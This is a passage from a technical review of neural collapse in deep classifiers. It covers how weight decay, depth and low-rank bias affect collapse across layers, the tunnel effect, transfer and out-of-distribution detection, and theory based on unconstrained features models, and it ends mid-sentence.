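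Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, trained fully connected networks with four and six layers on synthetic data, with and without batch normalisation, and measured collapse at the last layer for the worst class and the worst pair of classes. With batch normalisation, stronger weight decay brought the features of each class closer to a single direction (NC1) and pushed different classes further apart (NC2). They also proved guarantees of this kind, though the one for NC2 is much weaker than the one for NC1.

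Strong weight decay can have the opposite effect on NC2. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, put five fully connected layers on top of a ResNet-20 and trained the whole network with a weight decay of 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on MNIST. By the trace ratio, NC1 held at all five layers, but NC2 failed. Before the overall mean is subtracted, NC2 requires the ten class means to be perpendicular and equally long, and so to span ten dimensions. At the third layer they spanned eight or nine on CIFAR-10 and five to seven on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed count of the dimensions was 8.96, 7.46, 6.88, 7.04 and 7.73 across the five layers, lowest in the middle.

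Over several layers, a network under weight decay can carry the class information with a smaller weight penalty if it uses a few directions instead of many. Using few directions is compatible with NC1, which removes directions by moving every example of a class to one point, but it conflicts with NC2, because the ideal frame has to use as many directions as possible.

In one of the MNIST experiments, gradient descent found a solution that fits ten classes into five dimensions. There are ten ways to choose two items from five, so each class can have its own pair of directions. One class might be (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and another (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). After subtraction of the overall mean, two classes that share a direction have a cosine of 1/6, and two that share none have a cosine of −2/3. In the ideal frame, every pair of classes would have a cosine of −1/9. The angles are therefore unequal, but the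 class means are still distinct and every class can still be a single point.

Weaker decay allowed solutions closer to NC2. Súkeník and colleagues reached low-rank solutions easily on MNIST but needed high decay on CIFAR-10. So NC2 tends to improve with weight decay while the decay is moderate, but strong decay can make it worse again in a network with several fully connected layers. Decay values don't carry over between set-ups. For example, 0.0005 stopped NC1 in Rupa's networks, while 0.08 did not stop it in these experiments.

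### The weight matrix or the non-linearity

In *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) tested whether multiplication by the weight matrix or the non-linear function after it reduces the within-class spread in a fully connected layer.

Any weight matrix can be written as W = U S Vᵀ, where U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and S stretches or shrinks each axis. The layer first applies S Vᵀ, which picks out directions of the input and rescales them, then U and the ReLU. U doesn't change the trace ratio, so the ratio is the same after S Vᵀ as after the whole weight matrix, and any further change must come from the ReLU.

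They trained a fully connected network, a VGG and a ResNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with squared error, and gave the VGG and the ResNet a head of five fully connected layers. In each of the five layers they measured the trace ratio at the input, after multiplication by S Vᵀ, and after the ReLU. Most of the decrease in the ratio occurred in the multiplication by S Vᵀ, and the ReLU changed the ratio little. The network still needs the ReLU, because without it the layers would be equivalent to a single linear map that couldn't fit the data.

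To explain why the weights shrink the right directions, Beaglehole and colleagues use the *average gradient outer product*. For every training example i and every output c of the network, let g_ic be the gradient of that output with respect to the layer's input. It points in the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the output fastest. The average gradient outer product is the matrix

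G = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c g_ic g_icᵀ,

where N is the number of examples. It has large entries along the directions that affect the network's answers and small ones along the directions that don't. Earlier work had found that in trained networks WᵀW resembles G at each layer. Since WᵀW = V S² Vᵀ, this would mean that S Vᵀ shrinks the directions that have little effect on the output.

In the earlier example with two classes and two features, the second feature varies widely but is unrelated to the class. If the output depends only on the first feature, every gradient points along the first axis, so the only nonzero entry of G is the first one on its diagonal. Multiplying the features by the square root of G then removes the second feature, which lowers the trace ratio from 4.04 to 0.04 and leaves fuzziness at 0.04.

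This may explain why the result seems to contradict He and Su, who regard the non-linear step as crucial. They measured fuzziness, which, as in the example, doesn't change when the weight matrix removes irrelevant spread. Both findings can be right if the weights remove irrelevant variation and the ReLU helps separate the classes along the remaining directions.

Beaglehole and colleagues started the intermediate layers from weights at 0.2 to 0.3 times the usual scale, because WᵀW resembles G most reliably when the starting weights are small. At the end of training, the average correlation between the two was 0.74 for both the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and the fully connected network on MNIST, compared with at most about 0.04 for unrelated directions. The explanation in terms of gradients depends on this strong but imperfect match, although the location of the fall in S Vᵀ was measured directly and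 doesn't depend on it. With small starting weights, NC2 was also strong only at the last layer, unlike in the surveys by Parker and by Rangamani and colleagues. Beaglehole and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger starting weights in those surveys.

They also built a network in which the gradient matrix G is the only thing learned below the final predictor. At each layer, the method fits a simple predictor of the labels (kernel regression) to the current features, computes G for that predictor and multiplies the features by the square root of G. It then applies random weights and a non-linear function, with no gradient descent through the layers. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the features came close to complete collapse after 18 layers. Multiplying by the square root of G accounted for all of the fall in within-class spread, and the random step slightly increased the spread.

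A random ReLU layer increases the spread within classes relative to the distance between them, because it pulls distant points together more than nearby ones. For example, two unit-length feature vectors from the same class might be 30 degrees apart, and two from different classes 90 degrees apart. On average, a wide random ReLU layer reduces the squared distance within the class from 0.27 to 0.24 and between the classes from 2 to 1.36, so the ratio of the two rises from 0.13 to 0.17.

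The learned step compresses so well because of how G relates to the labels. Suppose the predictor is linear, f(x) = βᵀx, and fits the training labels exactly, with a 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Its gradients are the columns of β everywhere, so G = ββᵀ. After multiplication by the square root of G, the inner product of two examples x and x′ is

xᵀββᵀx′ = f(x)ᵀf(x′),

which is 1 if they belong to the same class and 0 if they don't. All the examples of a class land on the same point of length 1, and the classes are perpendicular to each other, so one step produces complete collapse. Real predictors are not linear, and the collapse then takes many layers. In an idealised case with more dimensions than examples, Beaglehole and colleagues proved that each layer brings the features closer to collapse by at least a fixed factor, up to a small error.

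### Which effects are causal

The researchers varied the depth, labels, optimiser and weight decay while holding the other settings fixed, so the differences they report are causal effects within those set-ups. The gradient matrix also has a causal effect in the artificial network, since removing that step leaves only random layers. In networks trained in the usual way, the measurements around S Vᵀ show where the spread falls, but not that the gradient matrix causes the fall. The rescaling experiment showed that the feature length at collapse is a by-product of training.

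Some of the effects are known from only one kind of network. The constant effective depth comes from plain networks with layers of equal size and no skip connections. The split between weights and ReLU and the loss of NC2 under strong weight decay come from fully connected layers, mostly on top of a convolutional network. The advantage of coupled weight decay has the widest support, because it appeared in two convolutional architectures and, in preliminary tests, in a Vision Transformer. But the experiments on optimisers and on the timing of collapse covered only the last layer, so it is still unclear whether these settings also change how compression is distributed over earlier layers.

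## Whether compression helps on new data and new tasks

Most of the measurements so far come from a network's own training examples, but people use classifiers on other images and often reuse the features for a different task. Compression could help because, when classes are tight and well separated, an image's features can shift further before it is misclassified. It could also hurt by discarding information that the next task needs. The evidence is mixed, partly because "new data" can mean new examples of the training classes, new classes of a similar kind, or images from a different source.

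### New examples of the same classes

Hui and colleagues define two forms of collapse on test data. In the strong form, every new example lands exactly on the point for its most probable class. In the weak form, it lands on one of the class points, but possibly the wrong one. Each form has to hold for training sets of any size, provided that training continues long enough.

The strong form cannot be achieved, because a network trained on ten images would have to classify all new images as well as the best possible classifier. Adding layers that replace the features with a one-hot vector for the predicted class, for example, would produce the weak form. But a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way showed neither form.

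Hui and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and stopped each run when the training loss reached one millionth. With more images, features within each class spread less on test data but more on training data. The researchers expect the training spread to reach zero at every dataset size if training continues indefinitely, so the increase may only mean that larger sets take longer to collapse.

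Galanti and colleagues, in their work on transfer learning, proved that collapse does carry over to new examples when each class has enough of them. For two classes, let V be the class-distance normalised variance on the training examples. With high probability, its value on new examples is at most

(V + B)(1 + A)²,

where A and B typically shrink like one over the square root of the number of examples per class. If the training classes collapse completely, V is zero and the bound is still B(1 + A)². This fits the finding of Hui and colleagues, since the bound allows the spread on new examples to stay above zero for any finite training set.

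### Does collapse improve test accuracy?

Papyan and colleagues saw test accuracy rise in most of their networks as collapse progressed, but longer training could explain that equally well. Mixon and colleagues found that networks also collapse when trained on random labels, where there is nothing to generalise. Collapse therefore can't show that a network generalises, as Galanti and colleagues note in their study of effective depth.

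One argument is that test error can be estimated from a network's effective depth, the layer at which the classes become separable. Suppose a network gets 5% of a held-out set wrong. If that set is relabeled with the network's own answers, 5% of the labels are wrong, yet the network still fits them at about its effective depth. So if no network that shallow can fit data with 5% random labels, the original network's error must be below 5%. A bound on test error based on this argument gave informative estimates where the older bounds it was compared with did not.

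The argument assumes that the network's mistakes are spread evenly over images and wrong classes. This is doubtful even for CIFAR-10, where classifiers tend to confuse cats with dogs.

Han and colleagues used grokking to test whether collapse and generalisation happen together. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the features within each class began to cluster while the network was still memorising the training examples, and tightened sharply when it began to generalise. In Sakamoto and Sato's MNIST experiment, by contrast, the spread within classes fell only as test accuracy rose.

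Han and colleagues think that *relative flatness* is a better guide than collapse to performance on new data. It measures how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly, adjusted for the size of the weights. They proved that full collapse leads to flatness as the classifier's weights grow, which would explain why collapse and good accuracy so often occur together. Penalising flatness throughout training cut validation accuracy from about 78% to 60% on CIFAR-10 and from about 43% to 38% on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. They call flatness necessary, but these results better support calling it helpful, since a network with 38% accuracy on a hundred classes has still learned a good deal.

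### New classes

Transfer learning usually means keeping the layers of a trained network and fitting a new linear classifier to their features. Galanti and colleagues proved that collapse can carry over to classes the network has never seen. Their proof treats classes as random draws from a common pool, as ordinary learning theory treats individual examples. The extra terms in their bound on collapse for new classes shrink as the number of training classes grows, as long as no two classes in the pool have nearly the same mean.

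If the new classes are tight, a few examples are enough to classify them. With n examples of each of k new classes, the expected error of the nearest-mean rule is at most

16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n),

where V is now measured on the new classes. For five classes with five examples each, this is 76.8V. Random guessing is wrong 80% of the time, so V has to be below about 0.01 before the bound promises anything. If the features of each class are spread equally in all directions and have 256 dimensions, a sharper version gives about 13V. These results explain why collapse could help, but they don't predict the accuracy of real networks.

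Researchers trained networks on 5 to 60 classes from four image datasets, then fitted classifiers to five new classes at a time. When the networks had been trained on more classes, features from the new classes clustered more tightly and accuracy on those classes was higher. This supports the claim that transfer improves with the number of training classes.

Galanti and colleagues' results are weaker support for the claim that collapse causes the improvement on new classes. The networks trained on the most classes transferred best, but their training classes were the least collapsed because those tasks were harder. Features of the new classes were also much less tightly clustered than those of the training classes on every dataset except one of handwritten characters. Stopping early also helped, as accuracy on one benchmark rose from 72.4% to 74.7% when the researchers picked a network from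 the first 60 epochs to avoid overfitting to the training classes.

Hui and colleagues consider a harder case for transfer, in which a network learns to tell animals from objects and collapses completely, on both training images and new ones. The network then maps every image to one of two points. A classifier built on those features can give only two different answers, so it gets at most 20% right on the original ten classes.

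They tested a milder version by training networks to tell odd digits from even ones, or four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle, and then retraining them to recognise each digit or kind. The more collapsed a network was at the start of retraining, the lower its final accuracy. But the more collapsed networks were later checkpoints of the same run, so longer training could also explain the lower accuracy. They also retrained all the layers, so the result depends on the network's weights as a starting point as well as on its features.

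The two groups can both be right. Galanti and colleagues trained on many classes and drew the new ones from the same pool, while Hui and colleagues tested whether networks could recover distinctions that were irrelevant to the first task. Most real transfer probably falls between these cases. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) suggests that, in networks trained without labels, the spread has to vanish only along the directions that matter for the new decision. Separation fuzziness similarly excludes spread outside the directions of the class means.

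### The tunnel

If compression removes useful information, the loss should appear at particular layers. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) looked for this loss in *The Tunnel Effect* by training linear probes on every layer of image classifiers. They found that in large networks the early layers, which they call the *extractor*, make the classes linearly separable. The later layers, the *tunnel*, compress the features further but add almost nothing to probe accuracy.

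They put the start of the tunnel at the layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, and also tried 98%.

| Network | Training data | Tunnel start (95%) | Tunnel start (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 7 | Layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 8 | Layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 20 | Layer 29 |
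| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 29 | Layer 30 |

The boundary is sharp in VGG-19, but in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 a small change in the threshold moves it by nine layers. In the fully connected networks, the tunnel began at layer 4 regardless of depth, which agrees with the constant effective depth that Galanti and colleagues found in plain convolutional networks.

Inside the tunnel, the numerical rank of the features fell to about the number of classes. This rank counts only directions with at least a thousandth of the largest variance, or about 3% of the largest standard deviation. Fully collapsed features would span one dimension fewer than the number of classes, so the tunnel moves the features towards neural collapse. The tunnel is also compatible with the law of equi-separation, because fuzziness can keep falling by the same factor at every layer after probe accuracy has levelled off.

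The tunnel forms very early in training. In a VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 steps. The tunnel's weights then changed much less than the extractor's, but resetting them to their starting values greatly reduced the network's accuracy. So even though the tunnel layers may not improve a probe's accuracy, the final classifier depends on what they learned.

Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then fitted probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on these *out-of-distribution* images, which come from outside the training data, fell across the tunnel's layers along with the rank. In most cases the best layer for the new task was the last one before the tunnel. For example, a network trained only to separate cats from trucks doesn't need the colour of the fur, and once the tunnel has removed it, a probe can't separate black cats from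 ginger ones.

### When the tunnel disappears

All of these experiments used 32 × 32 pixel images and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks under varied conditions and fitted 8,604 probes, testing each network on eight other datasets. They measured the tunnel's effect by the share of the best layer's probe accuracy that remains at the last hidden layer. If a probe on the best layer classifies 50% of the new images correctly and a probe on the last hidden layer classifies 40% correctly, the network retains 80%.

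This definition matters because accuracy on new data can start to fall well before accuracy on the training classes levels off. In one 17-layer VGG, the 95% rule put the start of the tunnel at layer 14, but accuracy on other datasets started falling at layer 9.

Averaged over the eight datasets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80%, and four retained at least 95%. The table shows comparisons in which retention differed clearly.

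| Stronger tunnel | Retained | Weaker tunnel | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 64.3% | Random cropping and flipping | 78.4% |
| VGG with 17 layers | 69.4% | VGG with 11 layers | 89.2% |
| VGG with pooling in all five stages | 64.9% | VGG without pooling in the first two | 84.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 62.8% | VGG with 11 layers | 87.2% |

The number of classes mattered most for retention. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, networks trained on 100 classes had much weaker tunnels than those trained on 10. Adding images to each class made little difference. Masarczyk and colleagues had also found longer tunnels with fewer classes.

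Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks trained on the full thousand-class ImageNet. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones. They therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and fills the whole network when the data are diverse enough. This fits Zhou and colleagues' probe results on ImageNet, where the layers that compressed most also improved accuracy most.

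Some of the separate effects are less certain. The comparison of ResNet-34 with the 11-layer VGG is meant to show the effect of having more weights per training image, but the two networks also differ in depth and skip connections. Retention is a relative measure, so a network that does badly at every layer can still retain 100%. A second measure multiplies above-chance accuracy on the training classes by above-chance accuracy on the new ones. On this measure, the 11-layer VGG scored 0.28 and the 17-layer VGG scored 0.25, a much smaller gap than in retention.

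### Learning a second task

A network that learns one task and then another usually forgets much of the first. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the extractor and the tunnel after each task. On the first task, the extractor saved after that task scored 92.0% with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the tunnel saved after the second task. The extractor saved after the second task scored about 51% with either tunnel. So the forgetting happened in the extractor, and the tunnels were interchangeable.

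They then tried to recover the first task by fitting a new classifier to the retrained network. The classifier reached 74.4% accuracy when fitted directly to the extractor's features, but only 56.1% when the features first passed through the tunnel. Shorter networks with at least as many layers as the extractor were about as accurate and forgot much less. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) builds on the tunnel effect to shrink networks while they train.

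Harun and colleagues got the opposite result with a ResNet-18 and 100 ImageNet classes split into two tasks of 50. Replacing the first tunnel with the second cut accuracy on the first task from 64.0% to 37.6% with small images, and from 74.4% to 54.3% with large ones. Retraining also recovered more accuracy on the first task when it included the tunnel, reaching 51.4% on small images compared with 45.6% without it.

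The two experiments differ in architecture, number of classes and dataset, so it is unclear which difference matters. The number of classes is a plausible cause, since a tunnel needs to preserve only a few directions for five classes, and those may survive a second task more easily than the directions needed for fifty classes. Tunnels are not interchangeable in all deep classifiers.

### Collapse in one layer and not another

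Collapse can also help a classifier recognise that an image belongs to none of the training classes. If those classes occupy small, widely separated regions of the feature space, an unfamiliar image is less likely to fall inside one of them. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of a VGG-17 trained on a hundred ImageNet classes. The more collapsed layers were better at detecting unfamiliar images (a correlation of 0.77) but worse for learning new classes (−0.60).

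They then built networks that handle transfer and detection in different parts. The encoder, the main body of the network, has an extra loss term that counteracts collapse by pushing each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. The projector, two layers above the encoder with weights fixed as simplex frames, encourages collapse. In the table, transfer error is the average over eight datasets. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Lower NC1 means more collapse.

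| Network | Features | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-17 | Unmodified | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Unmodified | 1.11 | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Small Vision Transformer | Unmodified | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
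| | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

The trade-off is clear within each modified network but not across networks. The VGG-17 encoder is far less collapsed than the unmodified VGG-17, yet it detects unfamiliar images better. The transformer's projector is slightly less collapsed than the unmodified transformer and is also better at detecting unfamiliar images. So something other than the degree of collapse must affect detection.

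The gains in transfer may come from the change in normalisation method. Harun and colleagues replaced batch normalisation in the encoder with a method that doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. When they kept batch normalisation in the VGG-17, transfer error was 52.0%, worse than in the unmodified network, so the extra loss term alone was not enough to improve transfer. The replacement also weakened collapse, so the gains could still come from weaker collapse, as they argue.

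Comparing the layers of one network always mixes the effect of collapse with that of depth. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) instead compared the last hidden layers of networks that differed in architecture, optimiser, learning rate and weight decay. They found networks with nearly the same accuracy on their training classes but very different accuracy on new ones.

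To explain the differences, they treated each class as a cloud of points and asked how many dimensions are needed to keep the clouds apart. N is the smallest number of dimensions onto which one can project the features at random and still have at least an even chance that the classes are linearly separable. It depends on the number of classes P, the clouds' effective dimension D, their effective radius R, and a factor between 0 and 1 called utility, Ψ:

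N = P·D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²)).

Halving D halves N, so lower-dimensional clouds make the training classes easier to separate. But across the networks, both low dimension and low utility were associated with poor accuracy on new classes. Low utility makes the training classes harder to separate, so poor transfer isn't simply a result of good separation. Dimension and utility both correlated with transfer much more strongly than accuracy on the training classes did.

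Chou and colleagues then checked 20 architectures for which PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. Where the older weights had higher dimension and utility, they also did better on new classes. The two sets come from different training recipes, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that ImageNet accuracy alone is not enough for choosing weights when reusing a network's features.

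## Theory in which the features are free variables

A network can fit its training labels without collapsing, and less collapsed features often transfer better, so theorists have tried to explain why training so often ends in collapse. Most of them leave out every layer below the last and treat the last-layer features of the training examples as variables that the optimiser sets directly, along with the classifier's weights. Mixon, Parshall and Pi introduced this simplification, the *unconstrained features model*, in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020). Zhu, Ding and colleagues justify it in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) on the grounds that modern networks have enough weights to give their training examples almost any features.

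### Why one layer of free features collapses

Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, solved the version with squared error. Suppose there are C classes with n examples each, so N = Cn examples in all. Example i has a feature vector hᵢ and a target yᵢ, with a 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Without offsets, the problem is to choose W and all the hᵢ so as to minimise

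(1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W hᵢ − yᵢ‖² + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. The two penalties stand in for weight decay.

NC1 follows in two steps. Hold W fixed. Each feature vector then appears only in its own terms, so the problem splits into N separate ones. Setting the gradient for one example to zero gives Wᵀ(Wh − y) + λh = 0, with λ = Nλ_H, and so

h = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹Wᵀy.

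This is the solution of a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on size. The formula depends on the example only through its label, so two examples with the same label get the same features. This holds for every W, including the best one. The penalty on the features is essential because without it, one could add to h any vector that W maps to zero, and Tirer and Bruna note that training from a random start then usually ends without collapse.

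For NC2, let M be the matrix whose C columns are the class means, before any centring. The best W for a given M is another ridge solution. Substituting it leaves an expression that depends only on the singular values s₁, …, s_C of M:

Σₖ [ (λ_W/2)/(sₖ² + Cλ_W) + (nλ_H/2) sₖ² ].

As the singular value sₖ grows, the second term rises and the first term falls, because longer features are easier to fit with small weights. This trade-off is the same for every singular value and has a single optimum, so all of them take the same value s. Then MᵀM = s²I, which makes the class means equally long and perpendicular. Subtracting the overall mean leaves them equally long, with equal angles between them, so they form the simplex frame. The best W is a multiple of Mᵀ, which gives NC3. The argument needs equal class sizes, since otherwise the classes carry different weights in the sum.

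The common value is s² = (1 − c)√(λ_W/(nλ_H)), with c = C√(nλ_Hλ_W), and the network's score for the correct class is 1 − c. In one of Tirer and Bruna's simulations, with four classes of 50 examples and both penalties at 0.005, c is about 0.14, so the best solution scores 0.86 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If c is 1 or more, the best solution sets all features and weights to zero. With an unpenalised offset in the classifier, the class means form the simplex frame without centring.

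Zhu and colleagues proved that, for the cross-entropy loss with weight decay, simplex frames are the only global minima and every other point where the gradient is zero is a *strict saddle*, from which the loss curves downward in at least one direction. Gradient descent can escape such points, so in this model any standard optimiser should find collapse. They also fixed the classifier of a ResNet-18 as a simplex frame and cut the feature dimension to the number of classes, which reduced memory use by over 20% without hurting test accuracy.

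### Adding layers above the features

A model with only one level of features cannot describe how features change with depth. Tirer and Bruna added a second weight matrix, so that the output is W₂W₁H₁, where H₁ is the matrix of free features and each of the three matrices is penalized. At the optimum, H₁ and W₁H₁ both collapse completely. This does not match trained networks well, because their deepest features collapse furthest.

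They then put a ReLU between the two weight matrices. The features after the ReLU again collapse to perpendicular class means if the ReLU leaves the sum of the singular values unchanged at the optimum. They could not prove this condition, but it held in every simulation. With the ReLU, the two levels of features collapsed to different degrees during training, much like the layers of a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST.

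Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023), in *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, dropped the condition and allowed any number of layers. Their *deep unconstrained features model* applies L weight matrices, with ReLUs between them, to the free features. They proved that with two classes every optimal solution is collapsed, unless the penalties are so strong that the optimum is zero. In a collapsed solution, NC1 holds at every layer, and above the lowest layer the class means are perpendicular and the weights line up with them. With two weight matrices, 5,000 examples per class and equal penalties, the optimum is zero when the penalty is above about 0.012.

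The proof fixes the singular values of the features at each layer and then optimises the weight matrices one at a time, starting from the top. The smallest possible penalty for each matrix depends only on the singular values directly below and above it. With two classes there are two singular values per layer, and the objective splits into two identical problems, one for each singular value. The solution is unique, so the two singular values are equal at every layer and the class means are perpendicular.

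Súkeník and colleagues also tested whether a real network can produce the features that the model treats as free variables. They trained a small deep model with free features until it collapsed, kept its weight matrices, and replaced the free features with the output of an untrained ResNet-20, which destroyed the collapse. When they then trained only the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the collapse returned. This supports the assumption for training data, though the test is easier than ordinary training because the upper layers already had weights from a collapsed model.

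### The low-rank objection

A year later, Súkeník and colleagues showed that the result for two classes does not extend to many. The reason is the cost of passing information through several penalised matrices. If M matrices multiply together to give a matrix X with singular values sᵢ, the smallest possible total of their squared entries is

M Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/M).

With one matrix, this total is the sum of the squared singular values. As M grows, sᵢ^(2/M) approaches 1 for every nonzero singular value, so the total approaches M times the rank of X. Ten directions of strength 1 and five directions of strength 2 give totals of 10 and 20 with one matrix, 20 and 20 with two, and 50 and 33 with five. The advantage of using few directions therefore grows with depth.

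A simplex frame uses as many directions as possible. Súkeník and colleagues constructed an alternative, the same one that gradient descent found on MNIST, in which each of ten classes has its own pair out of five directions. They had to show that the last layers can still separate the ten classes. Before the final ReLU, there is one unit for every pair of directions. Up to scale, its value is −2 for the class with that pair, 0 for the six classes that share one direction with that pair, and 2 for the three that share none. These ten units span only five dimensions. The ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the units then span all ten dimensions and the last weight matrix can fit the labels.

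This arrangement has a lower loss than collapse when there are at least four weight matrices and six classes, or three weight matrices and ten classes. In simulations, collapse stopped being optimal with fewer classes, from three classes with four matrices and from seven classes with three matrices. With C classes, the arrangement uses about √(2C) directions in the intermediate layers, while collapse uses C, so the advantage grows with the number of classes.

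Gradient descent finds such solutions. In a simulated model with four weight matrices and ten classes, the intermediate layers ended with ranks between 5 and 8, and the loss was lower than that of any collapsed solution. When the researchers put a ResNet-20 below the four layers and penalised only its output and the layers above it, the ranks on CIFAR-10 were 5 or 6.

The four properties fare differently:

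- NC1 survives. Súkeník and colleagues proved that it holds at the last layer of every optimal solution. The ridge argument is no longer enough, because with ReLUs in between, one label could have several equally good feature vectors. Their proof rules this out by showing that the last weight matrix could not be optimal for two different ones at once. For the lower layers they have only an approximate result, with a smoothed ReLU, but every solution they found by training satisfied NC1.
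- NC2 fails in the intermediate layers. It also fails at the last layer in their construction and their experiments, though they have no proof that it must.
- NC3 loses its meaning in this model, because its definition there compares the weights with perpendicular class means.
- NC4 isn't part of their analysis, but on the training examples it follows from NC1 if the class means are distinct and the network makes no mistakes.

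Collapse can be suboptimal even without the penalties, which, unlike real weight decay, act directly on the features. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied unpenalised cross-entropy with L weight matrices on free features and no ReLUs. Without a penalty, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and in the long run training favours arrangements with a large *margin* for their size, where the margin is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score of a wrong class. They proved that collapse isn't the best arrangement with at least six classes for L = 2, or with at least four for L ≥ 3.

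The table illustrates the effect for ten classes, with every matrix given the same total size. It compares the margins of two alternative arrangements with that of the simplex frame. One puts the classes in five pairs, with the two classes in each pair at opposite ends of their own direction. The other spaces the ten classes evenly around a circle, which takes only two dimensions.

| Weight matrices (L) | Simplex frame | Five pairs | Circle |
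|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1 | 7.0 | 33 |

Placing ten classes on a circle separates them poorly, since neighbours are only 36 degrees apart. But a matrix of fixed norm can amplify each direction much more if it uses two directions instead of nine, and this advantage multiplies with every layer. Garrod and colleagues proved that the circle is the best arrangement in the limit of infinite depth, at least among solutions that satisfy NC1 and some symmetry conditions. They point out that such a network becomes more confident but less able to tell classes apart. In their experiments with a ResNet-20 under a fully connected head, lower-rank solutions generally had worse test accuracy.

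### Why collapse appears anyway

These results don't explain why the surveys found something close to simplex frames in many networks. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, offered an explanation based on the shape of the loss. They used cross-entropy with penalties and linear layers, where collapse is again not optimal. But when the penalty is small, there are collapsed solutions where the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downward in any direction, so gradient descent can settle there. In the model with one layer, by contrast, every such point is a global minimum.

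Garrod and Keating also argue that collapsed solutions take up more of the space of weights in wide networks. Many settings of the weights give the same output, and these settings form a surface in that space. In narrow networks, this surface has a lower dimension for collapsed solutions than for solutions of rank r. As the width grows, the ratio of the first dimension to the second rises towards (C − 1)/r, which is 1.8 for ten classes and rank five. Flatness doesn't separate the two kinds of solution, because the ratio of their curvatures tends to a constant as the penalty shrinks.

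In simulations, collapse became more frequent with greater width and weaker penalties, as the argument suggests. Súkeník and colleagues had seen the same and found that, oddly, wider models ended at a higher loss as a result. But a count of dimensions doesn't determine which solution gradient descent reaches. Garrod and Keating call their explanation heuristic, and low-rank solutions still appeared at widths where collapse had the larger surface.

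The 2026 work by Garrod and colleagues follows training itself. For a special starting point, they reduced it to equations for the strengths aᵢ of the directions in the network's output. While the strengths are small, each one grows roughly as

daᵢ/dt ≈ aᵢ^(2L/(L+1)).

With one weight matrix, the exponent is 1, so all the directions grow by the same factor, and the next term in the equation evens them out. With three matrices, the exponent is 1.5, so a direction four times as strong as another has twice the relative growth rate. Small initial differences widen, and the network can end up with a few strong directions.

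Random starting weights in a wide network counteract this. Garrod and colleagues proved that as the width goes to infinity and the starting weights shrink, the first movement of the outputs points exactly towards the simplex frame. The directions then start out nearly equal, and their differences have little time to grow before the weights reach a size at which collapse is stable. The ResNet-20 experiments were consistent with this, as the rank fell with the depth of the head and generally rose with its width. This explanation is better than counting dimensions because it describes a path that training could take, though the proofs cover only linear layers and the equations need the special starting point.

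Garrod and colleagues also suspect that skip connections matter. Most of the networks in the 2020 study had them, and VGG, which lacks them, showed the weakest collapse.

### Starting from the features of an earlier layer

All of these models reach exact collapse at several layers at once, or fail to reach it. In trained networks the spread within classes shrinks little by little. In *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed dealt with this by tying the free features H to a fixed set of features H₀, which represents the layer below. They added the term

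(β/2N)‖H − H₀‖²

to the squared-error problem. A large β keeps H close to H₀, as if only one simple layer lay between them.

For large β, the best H is almost the same as a short step of length 1/β from H₀ along a *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Throughout this flow the classifier W is always the best one for the current features. Take two examples with the same label and let δ be the difference between their features. Both feel the same pull towards the target, so the target cancels, and

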